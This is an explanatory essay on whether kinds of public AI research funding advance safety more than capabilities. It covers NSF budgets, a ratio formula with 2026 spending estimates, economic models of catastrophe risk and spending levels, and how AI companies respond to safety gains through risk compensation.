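# Which kinds of public AI research funding advance safety more than capabilities

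## The idea of steering research, and what governments fund now

Governments have funded research on artificial intelligence (AI) for more than sixty years. University laboratories funded mainly by federal grants did much of the early work on machine learning. Companies now spend far more than governments, but governments still influence much of what academic researchers work on. Some of that research mostly makes AI systems more capable, some mostly makes them less likely to cause serious harm, and much of it does both.

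Suppose a funding agency has $100 million for AI research. It could buy computing power for universities to share, pay for a benchmark (a standard test on which developers compare their systems), or fund interpretability, which is research into what goes on inside an AI model and why it produces its outputs. For an official who wants to lower the risks from AI, either of the first two could be a better choice than interpretability, which may seem the obvious one. The computing power might go to safety researchers who have none, the benchmark might expose a dangerous fault that nobody had measured, and interpretability research might help a company build a stronger model. The official needs to know which option would speed up safety more than it speeds up AI in general.

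### Differential technological development

The question rests on the principle of differential technological development, which means steering the relative timing of technologies so that risk-reducing ones arrive before risk-increasing ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002) as a second-best to prohibition. Bostrom argued that if a technology has large commercial potential, somebody will probably develop it even if it is banned, and that with the most destructive technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. Governments and researchers can still affect how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first. In biology, that would mean speeding up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) restated the idea as a principle about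 the relative speed of technologies, and included research funding among the ways to influence that speed.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, carried the idea over into research policy. The journal *Science and Public Policy* published a later version as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). Both versions name government research funding as a place to apply the idea, and both distinguish three kinds of technology that a funder might want early. Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the preprint, explains them in a chapter that draws on the joint work, *Differential Technology Development*:

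- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Sandberg's example is the permissive action link, a code lock that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Tools for checking that others keep to an agreement also belong here.
- Defensive technologies lower the risk and leave the underlying technology as it was. Seat belts and airbags are Sandberg's case, and vaccines would be another.
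- Substitute technologies do the same job with less danger, as the replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals did.

Sandbrink and colleagues cite low-emission energy as a precedent, since governments and others deliberately sped up the development of these substitutes. According to Sandberg, the price of a solar module has dropped by about 20% with every doubling of the total volume shipped, so ten doublings bring it to roughly a tenth of its starting level (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). Solar power took a long time to become competitive on cost. People kept improving it in the meantime, at first because fossil fuels are finite and later because of pollution and climate change.

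This is good evidence that sustained effort can change when a technology becomes usable, but it is a weaker guide to AI. Solar panels compete with coal plants and clearly emit less carbon. Developers build most AI safety methods into AI systems instead of using them as competing alternatives, and this may make those systems sell better and spread faster.

Sandbrink and colleagues say the approach is useful only if someone can foresee, or at least recognise, what a technology will do, and if someone can change when it arrives relative to other technologies.

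Critics doubt the first condition most, with some support from history. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. According to Sandberg, officials told him that the work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors let him publish it openly. American engineers then translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber. The censors failed to recognize a military technology, and a grants committee may not do much better at judging an AI method.

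Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) makes the objection more general, arguing that often nobody can say with confidence whether a technology is defensive or offensive. Nielsen's examples are nuclear second-strike forces, missile shields, brain-computer interfaces, vaccines and geoengineering. Many analysts argued that an American missile shield, though it looks purely defensive, would make the United States more willing to strike first. Some well-informed people tell Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, and others that they are obviously offensive.

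Bostrom's 2002 paper lists superintelligence, an intellect far beyond human level, among the technologies worth developing early, because it could help against other dangers such as runaway nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now say work on superintelligence reduces risk, and points out that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. In 2002, many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about AI. Nielsen wonders how much the way people sort technologies into safe and dangerous simply reflects what they are worried about at the time.

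Timing can be as hard a problem as prediction, because technologies depend on each other. Telescopes could not be built until there was clear glass. Researchers cannot examine the inner workings of a kind of AI model that nobody has built yet, so slower progress in AI generally can slow some safety research. Progress in AI can also depend on safety research, as when a safety method removes an obstacle that was keeping a system out of use.

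Sandbrink and colleagues do not claim to have disposed of either problem. They conclude that foresight and intervention are both "sometimes viable", and the preprint offers the approach as one lens among several for generating policy options. That is a modest claim, and it leaves open how often "sometimes" is. Sandberg goes some way towards an answer. Prediction is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, when improvement comes in small steps, or when the technology spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. Extra money does most in fields that few people have studied, or where a working technical core already exists. A funder also gets some comfort from numbers: a protective project needs only one willing backer, so it can go ahead even if most agencies misjudge it. (Dangerous projects enjoy the same advantage.)

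Sandberg expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mixed. AI is about as general-purpose as technologies get. This is a stronger argument against labelling AI research as a whole safe or dangerous than against choosing among narrower kinds of AI research, where there are fewer steps between a grant and its effects. A funder can at least argue in detail about the consequences of a test for one dangerous behaviour, or of a tool that checks a mathematical proof about a program.

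A more basic disagreement is whether to steer research at all or to speed up everything. The online post *Differential technological development* quotes Paul Christiano's argument that technological, economic and social progress have in the past improved both quality of life and society's ability to cope with challenges, so contributing to progress in general should be highly valuable. The post's reply assumes that such progress is limited, in which case a general speed-up mostly brings the same inventions sooner, while changing their order could decide whether the protective ones are ready in time. A funder persuaded by Christiano will put the $100 million wherever it yields the most science and will have little use for the distinctions that follow.

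### Capabilities, safety research and spillover

Capabilities are what AI systems can do across many tasks, whether or not they do it safely. For example, a grant to develop a model that beats the best score on a computer-vision benchmark pays for capabilities.

Safety research is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, beyond what better general performance would bring anyway. A more accurate diagnostic model harms fewer patients, but its developer wanted the accuracy regardless, and counting every such improvement as safety would leave no research to classify as capabilities. An example of safety research is a project to find out which features of a résumé lead a hiring algorithm to score it highly. An auditor can use the answer to catch a score that depends on an applicant's race, and the project does not make the algorithm better at ranking.

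Capability spillover is the part of a safety project's results that also makes AI systems more capable. Suppose a team looks for training data that will teach a vision model patterns that hold in the real world, rather than coincidences in its training images. The model should then fail less often on unfamiliar roads, which makes it both safer and more capable.

These examples are adapted from *Trust Issues*, a study of US research grants by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank. The study gave many grants only a primary aim, but added a second or third to some whose aims overlapped, for instance when a project promised both a better benchmark score and a model that was easier to interpret.

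### What the public money buys

Public AI funding covers several kinds of work, often within a single programme. The United States documents its spending in some detail, so it is a convenient example.

Public AI research funding has traditionally centred on general methods, which include new learning algorithms, language and vision systems, robotics and theory. The big recent announcements have been for mission AI, which is built or adapted for a government task such as energy research, health, defence or weather forecasting. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Genesis Mission describes an order for the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into an AI platform for running experiments. In July 2026 the US government pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science, as Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed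 scientific research*. That same week, the most senior White House science official told Congress that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027.

Agencies also fund shared resources. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research across the sciences, runs a pilot of a National AI Research Resource that gives researchers access to computing and data, and it has added state and regional hubs for the same purpose. NSF also pays for test beds (controlled settings for trying out AI systems). Agencies also fund research on interpretability, on robustness (keeping a system reliable in conditions unlike those of its training), and on formal verification (producing a mathematical proof, checkable by computer, that a system meets a stated specification). A few small programmes, such as NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, set money aside specifically for safety.

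How much funding goes to each kind is hard to find out. NSF had published no breakdown when the Federation of American Scientists looked into it, so the federation's analysts made their own for NSF's computing directorate, the agency's main funder of AI research. A keyword search of the public award database returned about 1,000 grants for each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022. The analysts drew 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, discarded the grants that were not about AI, and sorted the rest by hand.

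About 10–15% of the AI money each year went to what the analysts call trustworthy AI. Robustness received about 6%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. The share for privacy-preserving methods grew from under 1% in 2018 to 5 or 6% in 2022, for reasons the analysts could not determine. Grants with at least a partial focus on any of these areas received roughly 18% of the money over the five years. The total showed no clear trend, even though official strategy documents increasingly emphasized trustworthiness.

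The analysts say their figures are neither exact nor conclusive. The boundaries between categories are unclear, the sorting depended on individual judgement, and an abstract may leave out aims that appear in the full application. The samples are also small. If grants are similar in size, a 2% share of at most 100 grants is one or two grants a year, so the study could easily have missed a doubling of interpretability funding.

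Two of the sorting rules matter more for the choice between computing, a benchmark and interpretability. The analysts counted generally useful resources, such as university computing clusters, as capabilities. This is a reasonable default, but a cluster's effect depends on who uses it and for what, so the rule assumes an answer to the question a funder would want to investigate. They also counted privacy and fairness research as trustworthy AI. That research addresses real harms, but someone mainly worried about catastrophic accidents or misuse would look first at robustness and interpretability, which together make up about 8%. Some of that 8% will have also advanced capabilities.

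All of this is history. The last grants in the sample date from September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, and nobody should read the shares as a description of today's portfolio. NSF's more recent budgets give totals:

| Fiscal year (October to September) | NSF funding for AI, $ million | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 635.65 | Spending plan |
| 2025 | 965.18 | Spending plan |
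| 2026 | 655.23 | Request to Congress |
| 2027 | 655.23 | Request to Congress |

The figures for 2024 and 2026 come from NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of its 2026 request, and the others from NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). The 2027 request is about a third below the 2025 plan. Small differences mean little, because NSF cautions that the totals may overlap with other topics and its website gives the figure only as "over $700 million each year".

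The $100 million in the opening example would be about 15% of the 2027 request, but perhaps two to three times what trustworthy AI received in the computing directorate's 2024 plan. The directorate planned to spend $342 million on AI that year. If the old 10–15% share still held, which is a guess, trustworthy AI would have received between $34 million and $51 million.

Compared with the 2024 plan, NSF's 2026 request would cut AI spending in the computing directorate to $285 million, while raising it from $20 million to $50 million in biology and from about $2 million to $24 million in the geosciences. This suggests a shift towards using AI in other sciences, although a directorate's budget doesn't show what kind of research it funds, and biologists sometimes invent new AI methods.

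The president's budget requests are a poor guide to what agencies receive. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave all five agencies covered in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* more than the president had requested. Congress had still not settled the fiscal 2027 amounts in November 2026, and stopgap funding was due to run out on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

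NSF has changed how it words its aims over the past year, and one change is confusing. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered that "super intelligence" replace "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Some agencies still write "AI" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026), but NSF's *Super Intelligence* page uses the new term for the whole field, not in Bostrom's sense. NSF presents its investments there as a way to make discoveries, turn them over to American enterprise, and build the workforce for "U.S. global leadership and economic competitiveness".

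Safety appears in the details of NSF's requests. The 2026 request listed "explainability and robustness" and software engineering for reliable AI programs among its foundational topics. In the 2027 request, NSF dropped the software engineering and changed the other entry to "interpretability, control and robustness". That entry is one of about a dozen, including the theory of algorithms and cybersecurity, and NSF gives no dollar figure for any of them.

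## How to estimate a grant's effect on safety relative to capabilities

An official choosing between grants needs to know what each grant would change, which a breakdown of NSF's budget doesn't show. One measure of this is the differential effect, which compares the proportional gain in safety a grant causes with the proportional gain in capabilities. The comparison uses proportions because the two fields differ so much in size. An extra $100 million would add noticeably to the world's safety research, while AI companies spend that much in less than a day.

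### The arithmetic

The estimate needs seven quantities:

- *g* is the size of the grant.
- *k* is its additionality, the share of the funded work that would not have happened without it.
- *a* is the share of the results that serve safety.
- *b* is the share that serve capabilities. A result can serve both, so *a* and *b* may add up to more than 1.
- *S* is what the world spends on safety research in a year.
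- *C* is what the world spends on capabilities in a year.
- *m* is how much more a dollar of spillover advances capabilities than an ordinary dollar of capability spending does.

Only *k* × *g* dollars pay for work that would not otherwise have happened. A share *a* of that work adds to a field that spends *S* a year, so

safety gain ≈ *k* × *a* × *g* / *S*

A share *b* of the same work spills over into capabilities, and each of those dollars counts *m* times, so

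capability gain ≈ *k* × *m* × *b* × *g* / *C*

The grant favours safety when the first figure is larger than the second. Both figures contain *k* and *g*, which cancel, so this is true when *m* × *b* / *a* is smaller than *C* / *S*.

The multiplier *m* is the hardest of these to estimate. Much capability spending buys chips and electricity for methods that companies already have. A published idea costs little to copy, and every company can use it, so a dollar of spillover could advance capabilities as much as many dollars of ordinary capability spending. It could also advance them less than one ordinary dollar would, if the companies had already found the idea without publishing it.

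Additionality changes the size of a grant's effect but not its direction. A project with *a* = 0.9 that other funders would mostly have paid for anyway (*k* = 0.2) adds 0.18 to safety per dollar, while one with *a* = 0.4 that no one else would fund (*k* = 0.9) adds 0.36. However, *k* cancels out only if the same value applies to the whole grant. Companies have stronger commercial reasons to develop the capability part of a project themselves than the safety part. If they would do so, the capability part has a lower *k*, and the formula understates how far the grant favours safety.

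Here is an example with invented round numbers. A $100 million grant has *k* = 0.5, *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.2 and *m* = 1, in a world that spends $0.5 billion on safety and $500 billion on capabilities. The safety gain is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.5, or 8%. The capability gain is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 / 500, or 0.002%, about ten minutes' worth of a year's progress. The grant favours safety as long as *m* is below 4,000.

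### Spending in 2026

The result rests heavily on *C* being a thousand times *S*, so both deserve real figures.

A good starting point for *S* is a table of private funders kept by Manifund, an online platform for funding AI safety projects. The 13 funders listed expect to give a total of about $1.85 billion in 2026, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The total counts some money twice, because the funders also give to one another, and it leaves out governments and companies. Adding governments may not change the total much, since even the high guess for trustworthy AI in NSF's computing directorate was $51 million.

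Companies matter more. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan gathers figures on Anthropic from its securities filing and published measurements. According to Gan, Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute (processing power) and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. At least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of the year went to something other than paying customers, and Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research compute went to safety. Multiplying these figures and scaling the result up to a year gives roughly $1 billion of safety compute at one company, before salaries. This estimate is shaky because the 73% includes free users and internal use as well as research, and the 6% comes from best-effort labelling of a single week.

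The largest plausible *C* is what the biggest technology companies spend on data centres and equipment. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have told investors to expect a total of $720–740 billion in capital spending in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) also gives a total above $720 billion, nearly three times the level two years earlier.

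Most of that money doesn't pay for capability research. Data centres also run finished models for customers, and the research group Epoch AI finds that the leading AI labs use only a minority of the world's AI compute. A much narrower *C* would count only research compute at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to research and development, as Epoch AI estimated for 2025, and 73% of Anthropic's compute spending does, the two labs spend about $41 billion on research compute. To be consistent, *S* should include safety compute at both labs. If OpenAI also devotes 6% of its research compute to safety, which is a guess, *S* rises to about $4.3 billion.

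The same $100 million grant then gives:

| Case | *S*, $ billion | *C*, $ billion | Safety gain | Capability gain | Progress brought forward | Favours safety if *m* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.5 | 500 | 8% | 0.002% | 10 minutes | 4,000 |
| 2026, broad *C* | 1.85 | 730 | 2.2% | 0.0014% | 7 minutes | 1,580 |
| 2026, narrow *C* | 4.3 | 41 | 0.9% | 0.024% | 2 hours | 38 |

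The narrow case is deliberately unfavourable to the grant, since it leaves out Google, Meta, every Chinese lab and all salaries. The grant still favours safety by a wide margin unless its spillover is unusually potent. But the margin is about a hundred times smaller than in the invented example, and an *m* of 38 is far easier to imagine than one of 4,000.

The choice of *C* matters even more for a grant in general methods. Suppose a tenth of its results serve safety and the rest serve capabilities. On the broad figures, the grant would favour safety up to an *m* of about 44, which seems too generous for such a project. On the narrow figures, it breaks even at an *m* of about 1. If a funder uses the broad *C*, almost any grant that contributes a little to safety will count as favouring safety.

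However, *C* / *S* is the same for every proposal the official is considering, so a mistake in it does not change which proposal has the better ratio. To rank the proposals, the official has to compare *m* × *b* / *a* across computing, benchmarks and interpretability, and none of those three quantities appears in a budget.

### Weak points in the estimate

*S* depends on whom one counts as a safety researcher. Manifund's funders also support training and policy work, which a stricter count of research would exclude. Another approach is to look at what companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* finds a clear downward trend in Anthropic's safety share, but acknowledges that the real share may not have changed and that the people building products may simply have become more vocal. *S* is also changing fast. The amounts Manifund lists for 2025 total about $570 million, close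 to the invented example, so private giving may more than triple in a year. As *S* grows, each further grant adds proportionally less.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes every dollar buys the same small amount of progress, when a few ideas may account for most of it. Suppose the grant has a 1-in-100 chance of producing an idea that speeds up the whole field by 1% for a year. The expected gain in capabilities is 0.01%, or about 53 minutes of progress over the year, which is five times the 0.002% in the invented example. An official who checked 20 similar grants would have about an 82% chance of finding no such idea, and might wrongly conclude that spillover is negligible.

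This objection weakens the estimate but doesn't overturn it. In the narrow 2026 case, the 1-in-100 idea would have to speed up the field by about 90% for its expected effect to match the grant's 0.9% gain in safety. Safety research presumably has rare ideas of its own. Still, a funder should probably spend less time estimating the exact value of *b* than asking whether the project could produce a general method for making models stronger.

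Returns also diminish, perhaps at different rates in the two fields. Early researchers solve the easier problems, so later money achieves less. Gan assumes that half of what a lab learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, for instance because staff learn from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety compute, so 1% more safety compute raises total learning by about 0.25%. For capability research, Gan assumes that the pace grows with the square root of compute, so 1% more compute raises it by about 0.5%. If these returns applied to the grant, they would halve the limits on *m*, to roughly 790 in the broad case and 19 in the narrow one. Gan chose these values for a scenario and did not measure them, but the same correction would work with measured values.

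*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives two reasons why safety work might become more valuable with time. More researchers can divide a problem between them, and as powerful AI gets closer, they can be more confident that they are studying the right kind of system. McAleese guesses that these two effects roughly offset diminishing returns, leaving steady progress.

### When faster science helps defence

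In the formula, a grant helps safety only through the share of its results that serve safety. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) describes another route, in which faster science overall could raise the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities. Matt Clancy wrote the report as a research fellow at Open Philanthropy. It is mainly about engineered viruses, and this argument is in an appendix.

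Clancy starts from a stock of known regularities in nature, which scientists enlarge by a fixed percentage *r* each year. Each regularity can become a technology. A share *d* of the resulting capabilities are defensive and a share *o* are offensive. Large organisations, such as the US government, can afford a new capability at once, while everybody else waits *T* years for the price to fall. Clancy assumes that only small groups use the offensive capabilities, reasoning that most people do not want to hurt others and that a would-be mass murderer has trouble recruiting.

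Defenders therefore draw on today's stock and attackers on the stock of *T* years ago. Today's stock is larger by a factor of (1 + *r*)^*T*, which gives

defensive capabilities / offensive capabilities = *d* × (1 + *r*)^*T* / *o*

The ratio rises with the growth rate *r*, even if science produces far more offensive capabilities than defensive ones. With a ten-year wait, raising growth from 2% to 3% a year improves the ratio by about 10%. The whole benefit comes from the wait, so if small groups caught up within six months, the same change in growth would improve the ratio by about half a percent.

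AI could shorten the wait. Clancy considers the possibility that it gives small groups immediate access to a fraction *x* of the capabilities they would normally have to wait for. The ratio then becomes

*d* / (*o* × [(1 − *x*) / (1 + *r*)^*T* + *x*])

(The report prints 1 in place of the final *x*, but the algebra gives *x*.) If AI opened up half of the new capabilities, the 10% improvement would shrink to about 4%. If it opened up all of them, growth would not change the ratio.

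This argument does not extend easily to grants for AI research. Clancy leaves risks from advanced AI out of the main analysis, partly because large companies outside the academic system drive AI progress. Their role also undermines the model's important assumption that large organisations defend against small groups of attackers. In AI, large organisations also build the most powerful systems, and an accident with such a system can happen without an attacker. The argument fits misuse by criminals or terrorists better, as long as new AI capabilities reach them late.

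Clancy also expects the effect to be small where the model does apply. If a dangerous period arrives a year earlier, people are exposed to it for an extra year. Clancy estimates that science that brings the period forward by a year would have to lower the annual risk of extinction by about 2% to offset the extra exposure. A year of scientific progress has typically lowered ordinary mortality risks by about 0.26%. If it lowered extinction risk by the same percentage, the ratio would improve, but total extinction risk would still rise.

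### Committing to safety before knowing how well it works

Gan models how a single AI lab uses its compute to examine whether a funder can sensibly commit money to safety without knowing the terms in the formula. At full speed, the lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. The model covers a "takeoff period" from when AI can automate coding to when it surpasses top human experts in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. Both numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats them as a scenario and doesn't claim they are estimates.

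In the model, danger rises with capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that scales down the danger at every later stage, so earlier knowledge applies to more stages. Extra compute for safety has to come from serving customers or from capability research, and a regulator limits how much service customers can lose.

Gan then makes the regulator fix the shares in advance, under 13 assumptions about safety research. In some, the research works only a quarter or half as well as expected. In others, knowledge loses half its protective value by the time the strongest models arrive, or the danger continues after the takeoff period. The regulator chooses the shares that minimize the worst shortfall from what a fully informed regulator would have achieved.

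In ten of the 13 cases, safety work does nothing for capabilities. In those cases, fixing the shares in advance raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points compared with the choice of a regulator who knew how well the research would turn out. That regulator would have chosen almost the same shares, because the quality of the research barely changes which feasible split is best. Moving compute from customers to safety also reduces customers' service by the same amount whether the research turns out well or badly, and it doesn't change the lab's timetable, so the regulator knows beforehand how much service customers will lose.

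The other three cases include spillover, with each unit of safety compute advancing capabilities a fifth as much as a unit of capability research. The worst shortfall in these cases is 5.9 percentage points when customers may lose up to 11.5% of their service during the takeoff period and can use all the compute the lab frees at the end of it. It rises to 7.8 points when they may lose up to 69.1%.

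Most of that shortfall comes from safety research that the regulator could have added but didn't. The fixed rule raises the safety share from 5% to 14.5% by reducing service to customers. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58.1% without spillover and to 58.7% with it, so the spillover itself adds only 0.6 percentage points of risk. Spillover also brings better models to customers sooner, which offsets part of the service they gave up. A regulator who had known this would have used that gain to raise the safety share further.

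This suggests that a grant-maker should find out about spillover first. In Gan's exercise, knowing in advance whether spillover was present would cut the 5.9-point shortfall to zero, while knowing whether safety research was unproductive would not reduce it. But Gan tested only one strength of spillover, within a single lab. Publicly funded research is usually published openly, so its spillover can reach every lab at once, and a rare idea of the kind described earlier could add far more to capabilities than a fifth of what ordinary capability research adds.

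### A better ratio and a lower risk

A grant can improve the balance between safety and capabilities and still barely reduce the risk from AI. Estimating its effect on that risk requires an estimate of how much risk a given amount of safety research removes. In 2022, McAleese roughly guessed that superintelligent AI would carry about a 50% risk of existential catastrophe if it arrived immediately, and that each year of safety research would lower that risk by about one percentage point.

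With the broad 2026 figures, the $100 million grant adds 2.2% to a year's safety research. If McAleese's guess is right, that lowers the risk by about 0.02 percentage points. The spillover takes away seven minutes of safety research time, which raises the risk by about 0.00001 points. The reduction is more than a thousand times the increase, but it is still a very small part of the original 50% risk. McAleese called the guess very uncertain, and the field has grown a lot since, so only the method is worth keeping.

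This calculation counts lost time as the only harm from faster capabilities, but competition between companies could do more harm than the lost time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three racing labs in the same 18-month scenario. Requiring each lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. A common limit on capability research, set to serve the labs' joint interests, would lengthen the scenario from 18 months to 69 and lower the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

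A fivefold increase in safety's share would be an extraordinary success for any funding programme, but in this model it still leaves worse-than-even odds. The exact numbers depend on assumptions that nobody can check, including the 75%. Even under less gloomy assumptions, labs that keep racing can reach dangerous capabilities before the safety research is ready. Labs may even speed up because of that research, an effect economists call risk compensation, in which people take more risk because an activity has become safer.

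### How much to spend altogether

None of this says how large the total budget for reducing AI risk should be. The Stanford economist Charles Jones treats that as a standard cost-benefit problem. In Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, a person gives up some consumption now to lower the chance of dying in a single AI catastrophe about ten years away. If *y* is the share of income spent on prevention, the best choice satisfies

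*y* / (1 − *y*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. For a quick calculation, Jones suggests an effectiveness of at least 0.01 and a risk of 1%. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01, 1% and 180 gives 1.8%, so it could be worth spending about 1.8% of national income every year to reduce the risk.

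The full model gives a higher answer. Jones assumes that half of the 1% risk is removable, and that spending an entire year's national income would eliminate half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of income a year for ten years. Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% across the simulations, and was at least 1% in about 65% of them and zero in 33%. All these calculations assume that future generations have no value. Counting one future generation the size of today's raises the 15.8% to 29.5%.

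One percent of US income would be about $290 billion a year, or roughly 70 to 160 times the estimates of *S* above. Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate in *The Economics of p(doom)* that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year, even on some of the lowest risk estimates among AI experts, which implies an even larger gap. Their figure assumes the risk would be removed completely. Jones's is more useful for setting a budget because it allows for prevention that works badly.

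Both results support spending much more than the world does now, but neither shows that research grants could use that much money well. Jones's calculation covers anything that lowers the risk, and the assumption about what a year's income would buy is a guess. A small field could not hire enough competent people to spend $290 billion effectively.

The choice of grants also affects how much is worth spending. In Jones's model, some spending is justified if a test value is above 1, and the baseline value is 3. If prevention worked only a fifth as well, the value would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero.

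## What AI companies do when safety becomes cheaper

The estimates so far assume that safety research lowers the risk from the systems companies deploy. A company can use a cheaper safety method to lower that risk, or to build a stronger system that is about as dangerous as the old one. It has a good reason to build the stronger system if its rivals might do the same. This is called risk compensation, and it can cancel some or all of what a successful grant achieves.

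### The safety-performance tradeoff

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled the problem in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager on an interactive version, introduces the model with a puzzle. If researchers found a way to make many AI systems act on human values with little loss of performance, and every company and government learned how to do it, why might the systems in use a few years later be just as risky as before?

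In the model, there is a limit to the performance a company can reach at each level of safety. These limits form a frontier, and a company can move along it to a stronger system by accepting more risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives an example of such a choice, in which developers may be able to build AI agents that explain their reasoning in a form people can read, but only by making the agents slower.

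A safety breakthrough makes a system of any given strength safer. Companies would keep the whole safety gain if they went on building the same systems. But some stronger systems that used to be too dangerous are now worth the risk, and a company that builds one gets ahead of its rivals. The rivals respond in the same way, and together they can cancel the entire gain. Some of this risk compensation would happen even without competition, because much of the harm from a disaster falls on outsiders and no regulator makes the company pay for it.

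In the model, companies can trade extra safety for performance only until they reach the "performance boundary", where any further performance is prohibitively expensive. Once a company is there, every safety improvement lowers the risk. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to be at the boundary, so small safety advances help most when companies are careless. Careful companies have held back on performance and can use a safety advance to increase it, so only the largest advances are sure to make their systems safer.

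Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find a similar result for rival states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. When the states are not yet using the riskiest version of a technology, making that version safer may tempt them to use it. If they are very hostile to each other, they are probably using it already, so safety advances start to help sooner.

### An example with two firms

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100. Each can build a cautious system with a performance of 1 or a bold one with a performance of 2, the maximum possible. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, so a bold firm beats a cautious one two times in three, and firms that make the same choice have equal chances. A cautious system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and a bold one has a 20% chance. If either system causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and both firms lose 100.

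Let *P* be the chance of at least one disaster and *w* a firm's chance of winning if there is none. The firm's expected payoff is

(1 − *P*) × *w* × 100 − *P* × 100

If both firms are cautious, *P* is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, and each firm's expected payoff is 44.1. If one firm switched to the bold system, its *w* would rise to two-thirds, but *P* would rise to 21.6% and the firm's expected payoff would fall to 30.7, so both firms stay cautious.

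Now researchers publish a method that cuts the risk of both designs by 90%, to 0.2% and 2%. If both firms stayed cautious, each would expect 49.4. But a firm that switches to the bold design alone would expect 63.0, and its cautious rival 30.4. The rival does better by switching too, so both firms choose the bold design. The chance of a disaster is then 4% and each firm expects 44.1, the same as before the method was published.

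The table gives the chance of a disaster for breakthroughs of other sizes. The careless firms still lose the prize in a disaster but ignore the further loss of 100.

| Cut in the risk of each design | Careful firms | Careless firms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% (cautious) | 36% (bold) |
| 25% | 3% (cautious) | 28% (bold) |
| 50% | 19% (bold) | 19% (bold) |
| 90% | 4% (bold) | 4% (bold) |
| 95% | 2% (bold) | 2% (bold) |

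The careless firms already build the strongest system available, so they keep the benefit of every safety improvement. They remain the more dangerous pair until a breakthrough is large enough to make the careful firms build the bold system too. The careful firms keep the benefit of a 25% cut, but a 50% cut makes the bold system worth building for them and raises the chance of a disaster almost fivefold.

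That jump is partly an artefact of having only two designs, which prevents either firm from becoming just slightly bolder. Modeling Cooperation considers a rise in total risk possible but "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because it depends on two restrictive assumptions: the safety improvement has to carry over to every level of performance, and the model has to use a particular kind of formula to determine who wins. The example satisfies the first by cutting both designs' risks by the same percentage. If the 90% cut applied only to the cautious design, neither firm would switch and the chance of a disaster would drop to 0.4%. A funder should therefore ask whether a safety method would also make the most dangerous systems easier to justify.

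*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that the chance of a catastrophe depends only on the least restrained competitor. Anyone more restrained than that gives up some chance of winning without making the world safer, so in equilibrium all competitors choose the same level of restraint. Whether they can sustain a given level depends only on the most reckless of them. Under this assumption, a funder who judges the industry by its most careful lab would overestimate its restraint.

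Economic models give different results on whether more competitors weaken restraint. In Polborn's model, the temptation to relax restraint is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of competitors. That is 0.25 for two and 0.09 for ten, so two rivals can be the worst case. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the opposite result. In that model, firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety, and a more fragmented industry puts more of it into speed. The number of labs is therefore a poor guide to how much of a safety gain they will trade away.

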